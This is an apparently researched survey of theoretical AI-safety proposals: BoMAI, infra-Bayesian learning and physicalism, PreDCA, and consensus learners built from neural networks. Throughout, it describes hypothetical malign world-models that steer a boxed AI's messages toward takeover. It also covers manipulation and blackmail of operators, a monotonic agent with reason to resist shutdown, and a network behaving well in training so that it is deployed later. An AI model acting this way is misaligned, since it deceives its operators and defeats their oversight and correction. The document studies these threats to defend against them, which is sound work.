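Cohen and colleagues can offer only informal reassurance about this period. They expect BoMAI to learn very early, perhaps from the mentor's episodes, that opening the door ends its rewards. BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, so they expect it to learn this long before it understands that world in enough detail to make elaborate plans.

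### Memory use in OpenAI Gym

The evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption comes from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simple simulated tasks with a public leaderboard. For each of ten tasks, Cohen and colleagues looked at entries that scored above the median and used neural networks, and picked the one whose widest layer was smallest. They treated that layer's width as a measure of memory, and the number of variables in the task's state as the size of the environment.

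Larger tasks did need more memory. Tasks with two to four variables needed networks with widths of 8 to 24, while two walking tasks with 24 variables each needed widths of 400 and 1,600. The harder walking task needed the larger width, so difficulty matters as well as size. Several of these networks were also trained to choose actions, not to model their surroundings.

The paper presents this only as preliminary evidence that the assumption is testable. It suggests that a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it. Even a clear trend in such a test would not establish the assumption, which has to hold for every accurate model that isn't benign, because one unusually compact exception could become the MAP model.

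### A world-model that steers

The memory-cell model contains nobody with goals. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* described a world-model that does, and that can steer BoMAI without making a prediction that anyone ever sees fail. BoMAI might be choosing among three messages:

| Message | True reward | Reward the malign model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A, the mentor's choice | 0.7 | 0.7 |
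| B, which helps the agents' plan | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 |

BoMAI prints B and receives 0.8, as the model predicted. The model's prediction for A also holds in the mentor's episodes. Nobody ever prints C, so the false prediction about it is never tested. The agents in the model can have BoMAI print any message they like, as long as it earns at least as much as the mentor's best message.

An ε-accurate model has at most a small chance of ever making a false prediction that BoMAI's own behavior would expose. So once the MAP model is accurate, its agents can't be waiting to promise a reward of 1 for a disastrous message that the operator will actually rate at 0.2. But the accuracy condition doesn't apply to messages that BoMAI never prints, so it can't exclude the model in the table.

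Cohen answered that the assumption about computing time that preceded the Space Requirements Assumption would rule this model out. If the agents choose B for its effects outside the room, the model's rewards depend on outside events, and if they choose it for some other reason, the model is benign. After some doubt, the commenter accepted that the assumption covered the dangerous versions.

### Scheming between episodes

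It is less clear that the newer assumption about space covers them. Between episodes, a world-model can use unlimited tape without penalty, so it could contain a civilization. Its members could simulate the outside world, find a message that would have the effects they want, and copy that message onto the short tape before the next episode starts. During the episode, the world-model would simulate only the room. It would report the true reward for the chosen message and for anything the mentor might print, and zero for everything else.

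A message of 100 characters takes up about 800 cells. But the malign model may also save space, because the true model needs enough tape to compute how the operator would react to any text, while the malign one doesn't have to cover most texts. Nobody knows whether it saves more than 800 cells. People usually believe the Space Requirements Assumption because modelling the outside world takes extra space. That reason doesn't apply here, since the agents do all such modelling when there is spare space.

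The model might even count as benign, because its rewards depend only on the text on the screen, the number the operator types and a message chosen before the episode began. None of these depends on outside events that BoMAI causes during the episode. If it does count as benign, the theorem could hold, and BoMAI itself would be unambitious, even though ambitious agents in its world-model choose what it prints.

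Christiano had found a similar loophole in the first version of BoMAI's prior, which penalized the time a world-model took during an episode but not the time taken to write that model. A program could calculate its predictions for the first N episodes in advance and store them in a table. He estimated that the time penalty would begin to matter only once N exceeded any number a trillion-bit program could output. Cohen conceded the point and gave a one-in-five chance that models containing agents with goals would dominate that version before the limit. The short tape prevents this workaround because a table of replies to every possible message would not fit on it, but a short instruction still would.

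Cohen was also optimistic because BoMAI plans with only its top-ranked model. When a learner averages its hypotheses, malign ones can combine their influence, and Cohen thought that a tenth or even a fiftieth of the total weight might be enough to take over the world. In BoMAI, a malign model has no influence unless it is ranked first. Christiano doubted that this would help, because he expected the top-ranked model to be malign under most possible laws of physics. A malign model ranked first would also have complete control, since no honest model could offset its influence.

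### Simulated superintelligences before the limit

Wei Dai asked what would control BoMAI in the early period, when its world-model was not yet accurate and the prior penalized computing time. An ordinary computer is thought to need exponentially many steps to simulate quantum physics, so the prior would heavily penalize the true model. Dai suggested that the leading model might instead contain an alien superintelligence that had found fast ways to predict the operator. The superintelligence would one day have BoMAI print something that took over the operator's mind, and then use the operator to take over our universe.

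The theorem allows this to happen any finite number of times. Each false prediction reduces the weight of the aliens' model, so the aliens must eventually stop, provided that people survive until then.

Cohen replied that the aliens must be running some prediction method, and that a program that runs the method directly is faster than one that simulates aliens who decide to run it. Dai answered that the direct program could be much longer. Specifying an intelligent being with a reason to invent the method might take fewer bits than writing out the method itself, much as the shortest program for getting a stranded robot to another star might be a general intelligence that wants to go there. If β is close enough to 1 for BoMAI to learn at a reasonable speed, the difference in running time hardly matters and the shorter program gets more weight. Christiano's objection to speed priors, that a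 scientist inside a hypothesis could derive fast approximations, supports Dai.

A smaller β would penalize the aliens more, but if it is too small, BoMAI's leading model outputs random bits. Cohen considered the random output harmless and proposed starting with a low β and raising it to the right value. Dai pointed out that nobody knows how wide the safe and useful range is, or whether there is one, and that finding its upper limit by trial and error would be dangerous.

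Cohen then suggested keeping β at a safe value and making BoMAI smarter in stages. Once BoMAI had enough data to make human-level performance possible, the designers would exclude every world-model that used fewer than s steps of computation per episode. They would start with s at 1 and multiply it after each episode by a fixed factor clearly greater than 1, stopping when BoMAI reached human level. Cohen assumed that a malign model always needs more computation, by at least some constant factor, than a benign one based on the same simulation. The rising minimum should then reach a good enough benign model first.

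Cohen said that the proposal needed more thought, and the minimum can undermine the time penalty. Suppose an honest model needs 1,000 steps and its malign counterpart needs 2,000. When the minimum reaches 3,000, versions of both could qualify by adding idle steps, and the penalty would no longer favor the honest one. The scheme would then be safe only if a more accurate honest model had already overtaken both.

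Christiano also questioned whether the theorem needed a special prior, since BoMAI tests a false belief about tampering whenever it acts on it, and the model responsible then loses weight. This can happen only finitely often, so BoMAI must eventually stop acting on such beliefs. Cohen did not want a proof that relied on trying dangerous plans and learning from the results. The bound on larger models supports Cohen's approach, because with a small enough β they probably never become the MAP model, and BoMAI never tries their plans. But Christiano thought that many things besides memory could cause the same problem, and the bound does not protect against a compact model that is inaccurate.

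### What the operator carries out

BoMAI's reward depends on what the operator thinks of its answers, so BoMAI tries to be convincing, and it is correct only to the extent that the operator can tell correct answers from merely convincing ones. Dai gave the example of a patient who describes symptoms and asks whether to get emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI would get more reward by saying no, because the patient would end the episode by leaving for the hospital.

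Dai thought it more than 90 per cent likely that, with long enough episodes and answers, the best way to earn reward would be something like hypnotizing the operator or teaching them a world view in which they ought to be generous to BoMAI. The operator might then spread that world view outside. Cohen thought a catastrophe unlikely because BoMAI would not be trying to cause one, and a surprising result is much less likely when nobody is aiming for it. This answer is reasonable unless the world-model contains agents who chose the message for its effects outside, because those agents would be aiming for such a result.

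Cohen and colleagues suggest putting two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, with both losing if the door opens early. Each would have a reason to expose the other's tricks. They also discuss blackmail, where BoMAI threatens to cause harm outside unless it gets a high reward. The operator could defeat this threat by doing nothing after leaving, since BoMAI can affect the world only through the operator.

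Dai mentioned the simpler precaution of limiting the length of the answers and the number of exchanges in an episode. This would make persuasion harder and would also restrict any agents in the world-model. If BoMAI could print only "yes" or "no", once per episode, those agents would control at most one bit of the information the operator carried out of the room.

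## What does infra-Bayesianism add?

The proofs about BoMAI and the pessimistic imitator assume realizability, but a learner on a real computer cannot hold an exact model of the world that contains it. Infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, is meant for such learners. Its hypotheses can leave parts of the world unspecified, and the agent plans for the worst that could happen there.

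In 2021 Kosoy and Appel extended the theory into infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which the agent searches for itself in a modelled universe and needs no bridge rule. Physicalism bears more directly on malign hypotheses than the basic theory does, but so far only the basic theory has proven learning guarantees.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

In ordinary Bayesian learning, a hypothesis is one probability distribution over what the learner will observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. The hypothesis doesn't specify how likely each member is. This is Knightian uncertainty, where there are no grounds for choosing odds. The agent values each plan by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, and picks the plan with the highest value. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*,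 an interview with Daniel Filan, Kosoy compared this to having an adversary choose the distribution.

Suppose an agent may guess each bit in a stream before it appears. A right guess scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and abstaining scores 0.6. The agent hypothesizes that the even-numbered bits are always 0 and the odd-numbered ones could be anything.

| Choice | Worst case on an even bit | Worst case on an odd bit |
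|---|---|---|
| Guess 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guess 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess by tossing a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Abstain | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent guesses 0 on even bits and abstains on odd ones, which guarantees it an average of 0.8 per bit.

A Bayesian agent that treated the odd bits as fair coin tosses would do the same here. Filan asked what an agent would lose by averaging over the set. Kosoy answered that any average is itself a single distribution, with guarantees only for worlds that match it. A mistake about the odd bits can then ruin what the learner believes about the even ones.

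For example, suppose the even bits are 0 nine times out of ten, and somebody sets every odd bit to 1. A Bayesian learner starts with two equally probable hypotheses. One is right about the even bits and models the odd bits as fair coin tosses. The other models the even bits as fair coin tosses and gives each odd bit a 90% chance of being 1. Each pair of bits favors the second hypothesis by about 0.32 bits of evidence on average, so after 100 pairs it is typically billions of times more probable than the first. The learner then abstains on even bits and gets 0.6, although guessing 0 would get 0.9 on average. A hypothesis that described the even bits correctly and placed no constraint on the odd bits would have been true throughout.

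### Sticking to a plan

An agent that plans for the worst case also needs a way to update its beliefs, and the obvious way fails. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball, and the agent wins a prize if it is yellow. Otherwise, the agent is told that the ball is not yellow and wins only by correctly naming its color.

Before the draw, the best plan is to name black. Black wins on both black and yellow balls, so its chance of winning is two thirds whatever the proportion of black to yellow. Naming red has only a one-third chance of winning if there are no yellow balls.

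Now the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. If it applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, the worst case for naming black is that the urn has no black balls and the agent cannot win. The worst case for naming red is still a one-third chance of winning. The agent therefore switches to red and abandons a plan it had good reason to make.

The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by recording how much expected reward each distribution assigned to the cases that did not happen. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), each member of the set is a distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b. The value of a reward f is λ times its expected value under μ, plus b. An urn with no black balls has 60 yellow ones, so its offset is two thirds. With the offsets included, naming black is worth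 two thirds under every proportion, and the agent keeps to its plan. If every hypothesis contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

### Could a partial truth compete?

Kosoy's threshold algorithm, like most consensus learners, needs a true hypothesis with some minimum prior weight. A learner can consider only programs it can run, and it can't run a complete description of the world. But it might be able to run a malign hypothesis, if the agents in that hypothesis find shortcuts that predict the learner's data well enough. The learner would then have malign hypotheses and no true one. A partial hypothesis, such as one that covers only how a demonstrator answers emails, might be both true and small enough to run.

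Partial hypotheses also help with the gap Wentworth found in the large-data argument, which arises when events depend on the learner's own forecasts, because a partial hypothesis can be true without predicting those events.

But a true partial hypothesis can still lose to a malign one. Suppose the agent in the bit-guessing example gives weight w to its true hypothesis and the rest to a malign hypothesis that agrees about the even bits but predicts that the next odd bit will be 1. In the worst case, guessing 1 is worth 0 under the true hypothesis and 1 under the malign one, so its overall value is 1 − w, compared with 0.6 for abstaining. The agent therefore follows the malign hypothesis whenever w is less than 0.4.

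The agent could instead combine the two hypotheses into one set without weights, which Aryal and colleagues call a Knightian mixture. The agent would then abstain on odd bits however little weight the true hypothesis had. But any other hypothesis in the set, however far-fetched, could also stop it from guessing on even bits. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic reward-seeker has the same problem, so it admits only its most probable models.

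Christiano's objection to speed priors also gives reason for doubt. A useful partial hypothesis, like a fast approximation of physics, is made of shortcuts. Leaving things out makes it shorter but means it guarantees less. A scientist inside a malign hypothesis could still work out the same shortcuts from a short description of physics. So partial hypotheses may let the learner include a true hypothesis without making it any shorter than its malign rivals.

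### What the regret bounds guarantee

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) prove bounds on how well an agent can learn with hypotheses of this kind. In each round, the agent takes an action, sees an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis assigns each action a set of possible distributions over observations. It is true if the actual distribution is always in the set for the chosen action, even if that distribution changes from round to round or depends on the agent's past actions. One of their examples is a self-driving car that can predict much about traffic from physics and common habits but cannot assign reliable probabilities to the quirks of individual drivers.

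Regret is the total reward that a true hypothesis guarantees to an agent that knows it, minus the total reward the learner gets. Several hypotheses may be true at once. A learner with low regret against all of them gets, on average, about the highest reward that any of them guarantees.

Appel and Kosoy prove upper and lower bounds that determine which sets of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds raised to some power less than one. For a problem with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, they prove that regret grows at most as H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The previous bound grew as H²(SAT²)^(1/3), which is larger when there are enough episodes. With 100 states, ten actions and ten steps per episode, the new bound is smaller only after about a billion episodes.

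They also improve a bound for linear bandits, problems in which an option's expected reward is a linear function of its features. Kosoy had analysed an infra-Bayesian version in a master's thesis. The algorithm in the 2025 paper is not computationally efficient, and it remains an open question whether an efficient one could achieve similar regret for problems with states.

The theorems replace realizability with the weaker assumption that at least one partial hypothesis is true. This is progress for learning theory, but it doesn't prevent a malign hypothesis from making a false prediction at a critical moment. A true hypothesis guarantees the same reward in every round, whatever the agent did before, so no mistake can do permanent damage. The agent also can't lose more than 1 in any single round. If a malign hypothesis predicts a perfect reward for a disastrous action, and nothing observed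 so far contradicts it, an agent with low regret has to try the action at some point in case the prediction is true.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. To keep the calculations manageable, it stores only the corners of each set, which is enough because updating never creates new corners. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, the learner had lower worst-case regret than classical learners. It also did better on Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible thousand dollars behind. The learner took only the closed box, which is the best policy.

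Newcomb's problem is a natural test because an agent cannot contain a full model of a predictor that simulates the agent. But the program handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no state that carries over between decisions. The tests did not include a hypothesis that predicts well for a long time and then makes misleading predictions.

### An agent that looks for itself

Hypotheses in the basic theory still describe the agent's own observations, so they need bridge rules. Simulators can therefore still gain weight by offering a simpler rule, which Kosoy told Filan might save them 100 bits.

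In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis is a joint belief about a physical universe and the outputs of programs. Each hypothesis can describe its universe in its own terms, such as particles or fields. The belief is joint because physical events can reveal what programs output. For example, if someone runs a calculation on a laptop, the number on the screen depends on the result, even if the agent doesn't know either yet.

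A mathematical operation called the bridge transform uses this joint belief to work out which programs the universe runs. It compares how the physical world would look for different outputs of a program. If the world would look the same whatever the output, nothing shows that the universe is running the program, but if it would always look different, the universe must be running it.

Some cases fall in between. Suppose a lamp would have a 90 per cent chance of being red if a program's output were 0, and a 20 per cent chance if it were 1. The two distributions overlap by 30 per cent (20 per cent on red and 10 per cent on other colors), so the universe runs the program with a probability of at least 70 per cent.

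The agent finds itself by applying the same test to its own source code, a program that takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room, the agent imagines its code receiving "red room" as input. It asks whether the universe would look different if the code then returned "raise the left hand" instead of "raise the right hand". If so, the universe runs the code on that input, and the hypothesis predicts a red room. The hypothesis does not have to specify where the agent's camera is. Kosoy had earlier suggested letting hypotheses refer to the agent's code in few bits, and the bridge transform does this for every hypothesis.

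### What simulators would lose

Simulators could still run the agent's code in their own universe, and the agent would still take that possibility seriously. But the true hypothesis would no longer lose weight for a long bridge rule. Kosoy and Appel therefore expect malign hypotheses not to be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one. If they are right, a consensus learner might need only a practical number of questions. Kosoy's prior based on random automata had the same aim. Nobody has proved a bound on the ratio of malign to true weight for either approach.

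Physicalism also gives less weight to some odd beliefs about the agent's own senses. In Kosoy's example, a towel covers the agent's camera. For an ordinary agent, "the laws of physics change when every pixel goes black" is only slightly more complex than "the laws of physics stay the same". A physicalist version of the first hypothesis has to specify that camera, or the agent's code, among everything in the universe, which takes many more bits.

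A physicalist prior could interfere with other remedies. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent relies on hypotheses in which all rewards stop after an unprecedented event. If the event is simple to describe from the agent's point of view but complex in physical terms, the prior would give such a hypothesis much less weight.

Physicalist agents do not count copies of themselves. A universe that runs the agent's code on some input 80 times is equivalent to one that runs it once. Kosoy defends this by asking what would count as a second copy. Two servers in different rooms might seem to be two copies, but it is much less clear whether one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors is also two. On this view, Taylor's aliens would gain nothing by building 999 forged predictors instead of one, although one forgery would still count.

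The agent also ignores what it would do in a simulation that starts with false memories. It takes responsibility for a choice only if the universe has run its code on every earlier part of the history and the remembered actions are ones it would have taken. Kosoy and Appel introduced this condition because an agent that cannot trust its memory cannot learn. The condition should also make manipulation harder. In Matolcsi's story of the Oracle, simulators can create just the moment of an important decision, but here they would have to simulate everything the agent had experienced up to then. A similar condition requires the computer that the agent uses for experiments to work correctly.

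### Why ordinary probability is not enough

The bridge transform relies on how the world would differ if a program had a different output, so the agent has to treat that output as open. If the agent's belief is a single probability distribution, the result is roughly that the universe runs every program, which is useless. This happens because the distribution already fixes the odds of each output, so changing the output would contradict the belief whatever the physical world looked like.

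The agent's own choices raise a similar problem. To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the part of its belief in which its code follows that policy. If its belief is a single distribution that gives the policy a probability of 1 per cent, the other 99 per cent is discarded and counts as no loss. The agent would then prefer policies it was almost certain not to follow. With Knightian uncertainty about its own behavior, the set contains complete distributions for every policy, so the agent can compare policies fairly.

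Kosoy and Appel proved several properties of the bridge transform for finite sets of programs and physical states. The transform leaves the original joint belief unchanged, and making that belief more precise never adds possibilities to the result. When there is a real boundary between agent and environment, and nobody can simulate the agent outside its actual history, a physicalist agent evaluates its policies as an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent would. These results suggest that the definitions are sensible, but they do not concern learning or resistance to attack.

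An ordinary learner might discover physicalism without help, since the Solomonoff prior includes every computable way of assigning probabilities. But a physicalist prior refers to the agent's own source code, and the ideal Solomonoff agent has no finite source code. Kosoy thinks an agent with access to a computer might avoid this problem by using short versions of its code, but would still rather build physicalism in from the start.

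### PreDCA and the search for the user

Kosoy's PreDCA proposal, later renamed physicalist superimitation, uses the bridge transform to work out whom an AI should serve. The original name stands for precursor detection, classification and assistance. A precursor is an agent that could have acted in a way that prevented the AI from existing. For each hypothesis, the AI does the following:

1. It finds all its precursors.
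2. If any of them is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, it discards the hypothesis.
3. Otherwise, it works out what its human precursors want and pursues some combination of their goals.

The bridge transform shows which programs were running before anyone switched the AI on. To decide which of these are agents, Kosoy and Appel measure how well each program's policy serves a possible goal. If only one in 1,000 random policies would do at least as well, the program scores about 10 bits for that goal. A program with a high score is probably an agent that has the goal. Because these programs ran before the AI existed, it cannot change the answer by later altering or killing the people concerned.

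Under a simulation hypothesis, the simulators could have chosen not to run the simulation, so they are precursors. The AI discards the hypothesis if it recognizes that they are not human. This would be one way to get something like the "atheist prior" that Kosoy expected to be very difficult to build. The hard part is the classifier, and Kosoy had no concrete plan for one when proposing this.

The AI also has to tell its user apart from everyone else who might have prevented its existence, and it does so by looking for the agent with the closest causal connection to it. It works out how soon a random action of its own would affect another agent's observations, and how soon a random action by that agent would affect its own. A user who reads every symbol on the screen and types a reply has a much closer connection than somebody far away.

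In a later version, the AI counts every precursor within a certain threshold as a user and keeps only the hypotheses that have exactly one user. Kosoy no longer thought this version needed a separate model of human psychology.

A critic suggested that simulators could make changes to the simulated world, too small for the AI to notice, so that they respond to the AI sooner than the user does. Kosoy replied that the simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can observe, including its exchanges with the user, or the AI will learn that the hypothesis is false. The simulators could delay the user's signals slightly, but the user would still be within the threshold. Kosoy was more concerned about a simulation in which the copy of the user is too rough to count as an agent. Handling that case might require a definition of a rough agent, which nobody has worked out.

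The definition of a precursor also fails when a hypothesis assigns probability 1 to a particular engineer having built the AI. Supposing that the engineer did not build it then contradicts the hypothesis, so the calculation gives no useful answer. Kosoy suggested also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the engineer's decision open.

The same critic argued that the bridge transform finds programs whose outputs the universe contains information about, whether or not the universe runs them. Suppose one program searches a mathematical theory for contradictions. Another simulates a person who gets an electric shock if the search succeeds, and outputs whether the person screams. Their outputs carry the same information, so the AI might conclude that somebody is suffering when a computer is only doing mathematics. Kosoy answered that simulating a person would produce many other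 outputs, and the physical world would contain information about those too. Running only the search would not produce this information. This seems a good answer for something as complicated as a person, but less convincing for very simple programs.

PreDCA also leaves the user less control than the other remedies do. Once the AI is confident that it knows who its user is and what they want, it defers to them only as far as their inferred goals require. Kosoy lists this as a weakness, since a mistake in the inference would be hard to correct.

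### The hope for an agreement theorem

Kosoy also hopes that physicalist agents would not need to filter out malign hypotheses. The idea comes from Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, which shows that rational people with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree about a probability. Ordinary AI agents have different priors because each describes the world from its own position. Kosoy sees the malign prior as an example of the resulting disagreement, in which an AI and its user have the same evidence but only the AI concludes that it is in a simulation.

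Physicalist agents do not privilege their own positions, so Kosoy conjectures that they would reach compatible beliefs under certain conditions:

- They live in the same universe, and neither has a special place in it.
- Each can see what the other sees.
- They start with similar priors.

If this is true, the user should also accept any simulation hypothesis that the AI accepts. The informal argument is that a simulation good enough to fool the AI forever must contain a detailed simulation of the user. Matolcsi's example of a farmer whom nobody would bother to simulate shows why this condition matters.

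The theorem may also require the two agents to have similar goals. That would be a problem for PreDCA, because the AI is supposed to form correct beliefs about the user before it adopts the user's goals. Kosoy has acknowledged that the argument might then be circular. Nobody has proved a version of the theorem for physicalist agents.

### More computation is always better

The main objection to physicalism in its 2021 form is the monotonicity principle. A physicalist agent's values depend on which programs the universe runs and what they output. Under the monotonicity principle, the agent can never prefer that the universe run fewer programs. For example, it cannot want a program that simulates somebody in agony not to run, although it can want one that simulates a happy person to run.

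This follows from how the bridge transform treats ignorance. A description of the universe in terms of atoms might leave out smaller things that are also running programs, and a more detailed description could always reveal them. The agent can therefore never rule out that a program is running, though it can be certain that one is. If the agent dislikes a program, the worst case is always that the program is running, whatever the agent does, so the dislike has no effect on its choices.

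For a monotonic agent, the destruction of the universe is the worst possible outcome, and creating another world is never bad, however miserable its inhabitants are. If the agent cares only about its own experiences, its death is the worst outcome and extra copies of itself are never bad. Such an agent would have a strong reason to resist being switched off. Most people can imagine fates worse than death, so a monotonic agent could not represent their values correctly.

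Kosoy and Appel thought the damage might be limited in practice. An AI with a monotonic version of its user's values would choose wrongly between the end of the world and something even worse, but it would face that choice only after things had already gone badly wrong. It might also create several separate worlds when only one was good. They did not expect it to have much reason to do this, except perhaps when trying to satisfy several users at once. It might then give each user their own world, and Alice's ideal world might include terrible things happening to Bob.

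### Ogren's reformulation

Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the restriction, using mathematics that Ogren credits entirely to Kosoy. A hypothesis is now a belief about what programs output and which of those outputs the physical universe reveals. The true outputs must be consistent with what the universe reveals, and a hypothesis can't assign high confidence to a program's output unless something in the universe computes it. In Ogren's example, a hypothesis can't include the knowledge that 7 × 9 = 63 if nothing depends on the answer.

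Ogren also defines a "conservative" bridge transform. The original transform keeps every possibility consistent with the agent's belief, including that the universe runs every program. The conservative one starts only from the possibilities in which the universe reveals as little as possible. Roughly, it treats a program as not running unless the belief contains a reason why it must be. An agent can then be sure that a program is not running, and can prefer that it not run.

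Ogren proves that the conservative transform always produces a valid hypothesis and can produce every valid hypothesis. Applying it a second time changes nothing. These proofs cover finite sets, and Ogren expects them to extend to infinite ones.

With the old transform, making a belief more precise never introduces new possibilities. The new transform loses this useful property. Suppose there is one program, with output 1 or 2, and only one possible physical state. Under the new transform, an agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program is definitely not running. If it becomes certain that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is definitely running, which it had previously ruled out. The old transform would have left both possibilities open from the start, so the new one achieves its freedom partly by producing conclusions that are more confident than the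 evidence justifies.

Ogren describes the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining hole. Researchers would first have to define regret for a physicalist agent in a way that makes learning possible, and then prove bounds on it. Kosoy told Filan that a simple bound should hold if the agent can do a harmless experiment that reveals which universe it is in. The agent should then do about as well as one that knew from the start. Kosoy and Appel did not prove this bound in 2021, and it does not cover the situation that makes malign hypotheses dangerous, in which the decisive experiment is irreversible.

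Kosoy has since sketched a definition that avoids risky experiments by having the agent learn only about mathematics. During training, a learning module runs calculations on a computer with no access to outside observations and uses the results to write a program, which a separate controller then runs in the real world. An agent may be unable to learn about the physical universe without falling into traps, but it can repeat a calculation as often as necessary. The sketch assumes that the computer gives correct answers and that the side effects of running calculations can be ignored. Because of the second assumption, it does not address the attacks through physical side effects that Kosoy has warned about.

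## Can any of this be done with neural networks?

A consensus learner defers when its hypotheses disagree, so it needs several of them. Training a neural network normally produces only one. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. It doesn't list alternative hypotheses or compute their probabilities, so building a consensus learner from neural networks requires another way to find them.

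### A hundred networks

One way is to train a hundred networks from different random starting weights and answer only when they all agree. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, abramdemski argued that these networks are a poor substitute for the hundred most probable hypotheses.

The extra cost was the least of the objections. If a training method produces a safe network 10 per cent of the time, abramdemski estimated that designers would need around ten networks for a high chance of including a safe one. If it does so 0.01 per cent of the time, they would need something like 10,000. (Ten independent tries succeed about 65 per cent of the time, and it takes 44 to reach 99 per cent.)

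These estimates assume that each network has an independent chance of being safe, which is probably far from true. Most of our uncertainty is about the training method, which all the networks share. In the extreme case, the networks are either all safe or all unsafe, so a hundred are no better than one.

Cohen replied that the consensus method is no slower than an idealized learner that follows the MAP hypothesis. Such a learner has to weigh every hypothesis to find the best one, so keeping the runners-up takes almost no extra computation. abramdemski accepted this but answered that neural networks are practical because SGD doesn't weigh every hypothesis.

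Designers could treat earlier versions of the same network, saved during training, as the runners-up. abramdemski expected most of these to be too similar to the final network to provide much information, and the oldest ones to cause pointless questions because they predict badly. Training also strengthens "lottery tickets", small parts of a network that happen to start with useful weights. Research on them suggests that a malign structure in the finished network would have had a precursor at the start.

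Cohen thought that no system can reach general intelligence without generating diverse hypotheses, so a capable enough training process must already be searching where diverse hypotheses lie close together. The task is then to extract several different models from a network. Cohen was not proposing to train a large network 10^100 times, and did not expect that to help much. Cohen counted this as progress because it is a definite problem that the many experts on neural networks could work on. abramdemski asked how anyone would check for consensus inside a single network, and Cohen did not have a method.

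### When no model is exactly right

The pessimistic imitator's guarantee depends on the true model staying in its top set. abramdemski doubted that any practical list of models would include a true model of a person. Even a brain with only 100 neurons, each with ten meaningfully different settings, has 10^100 configurations.

If no model is exact, a good approximation can drop out of the top-ranked models through bad luck. abramdemski imagined a learner imitating Sally, who has strong opinions about many unrelated things. A benign model, Ted, happens to be right about her taste in flowers, and a malign one, Jerry, is right about butter. Then butter becomes important to Sally. If Jerry predicts 20 of her choices with certainty and Ted gives each one a probability of a half, Ted's weight falls by a factor of about a million relative to Jerry's. Ted may learn quickly after that, but by then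 the top hundred models may all be malign, and they can agree on a false prediction.

Cohen answered that for every malign model that includes facts about butter, there should also be a benign one that does, so the outcome would still depend on the ratio of malign to benign weight. This seems right for a learner that searches through every model up to some size. Neural network training does not search this way, and Cohen conceded that a more efficient search might find Jerry but miss his benign counterpart.

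abramdemski also objected that the learner could not finish asking its questions in a safe training environment. For programs up to a given length, the best general bound on how long learning takes grows faster than any computable function of that length. The learner might therefore need a person at any point in the future. To Cohen this was a small cost, since one person could answer for many copies of the system.

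### A well-timed question

Malign hypotheses can control when the learner asks for help, which abramdemski considered the decisive objection. They might trigger a request when the person is likely to answer badly, or when the interruption itself would start a chain of events that ends in disaster.

Cohen pointed out that a malign model can do this only once, because the answer removes it. If it picks one moment out of a million, its choice conveys about 20 bits, and Cohen could not see how anyone would cause a catastrophe with so short a message. The designers could also add random questions, say one in every million steps, to make the timing less informative.

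A car that imitates a human driver might ask for help in the middle of an emergency. Cohen noted that an imitator does whatever the person would do on taking over at that moment, so if the person would crash, an accurate imitator crashes too, whether or not it asks. The remedy is to warn the driver a few seconds ahead and copy what an alert driver does. abramdemski did not consider this fully secure, and assumed that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could exploit any output it controls.

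Cohen's count is persuasive about messages from a single model, but less reassuring if there are a great many malign models, because each gets its own question.

### Does training pick the most probable hypothesis?

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Hubinger and Kosoy argued about whether Bayesian guarantees could apply to neural networks. Hubinger thought people would always prefer a more efficient method such as SGD, however much computing power they had. Kosoy replied that any effective learning method must approximate Bayesian learning in the sense that it learns from a reasonable amount of data whenever the truth has enough weight in some rich prior.

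Hubinger conceded this, but suspected that SGD behaves roughly like picking the MAP hypothesis from a simplicity prior. Finding that one hypothesis does not reveal the next 99. Kosoy suggested that varying the random starting weights, or adding noise to the search and gradually reducing it, might produce something like the top hypotheses. Hubinger answered that networks from the same training process behave very similarly, and that the differences seem to shrink as networks grow.

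Kosoy then proposed training one network to recognize its own uncertainty. The designers would generate a huge number of artificial worlds from a simplicity prior with limits on computing time. In each world the network would either predict the next observation or abstain. Because the designers made the worlds, they would know the true probabilities and could score the network against them.

Abstaining scores 0. A prediction scores

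1 − (1 − δ) × the largest value of (p + ε)/(q + ε),

where p is the predicted probability of an outcome, q is its true probability, and δ and ε are small numbers that the designers choose. (They are not the prior floor and malign mass.) With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a perfect prediction scores 0.1. Giving a probability of 0.5 to an outcome whose true probability is 0.01 scores about −22. If those were the only two possibilities, the network should predict only when its chance of being wrong is below about one in 220. Kosoy said that this particular formula was probably not quite right.

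Hubinger's main objection was that training a network on a reward does not guarantee that it will pursue the reward. In Cohen's scheme, the true model must approve every action, but a single network might have goals of its own and behave well during training so that it will be used later.

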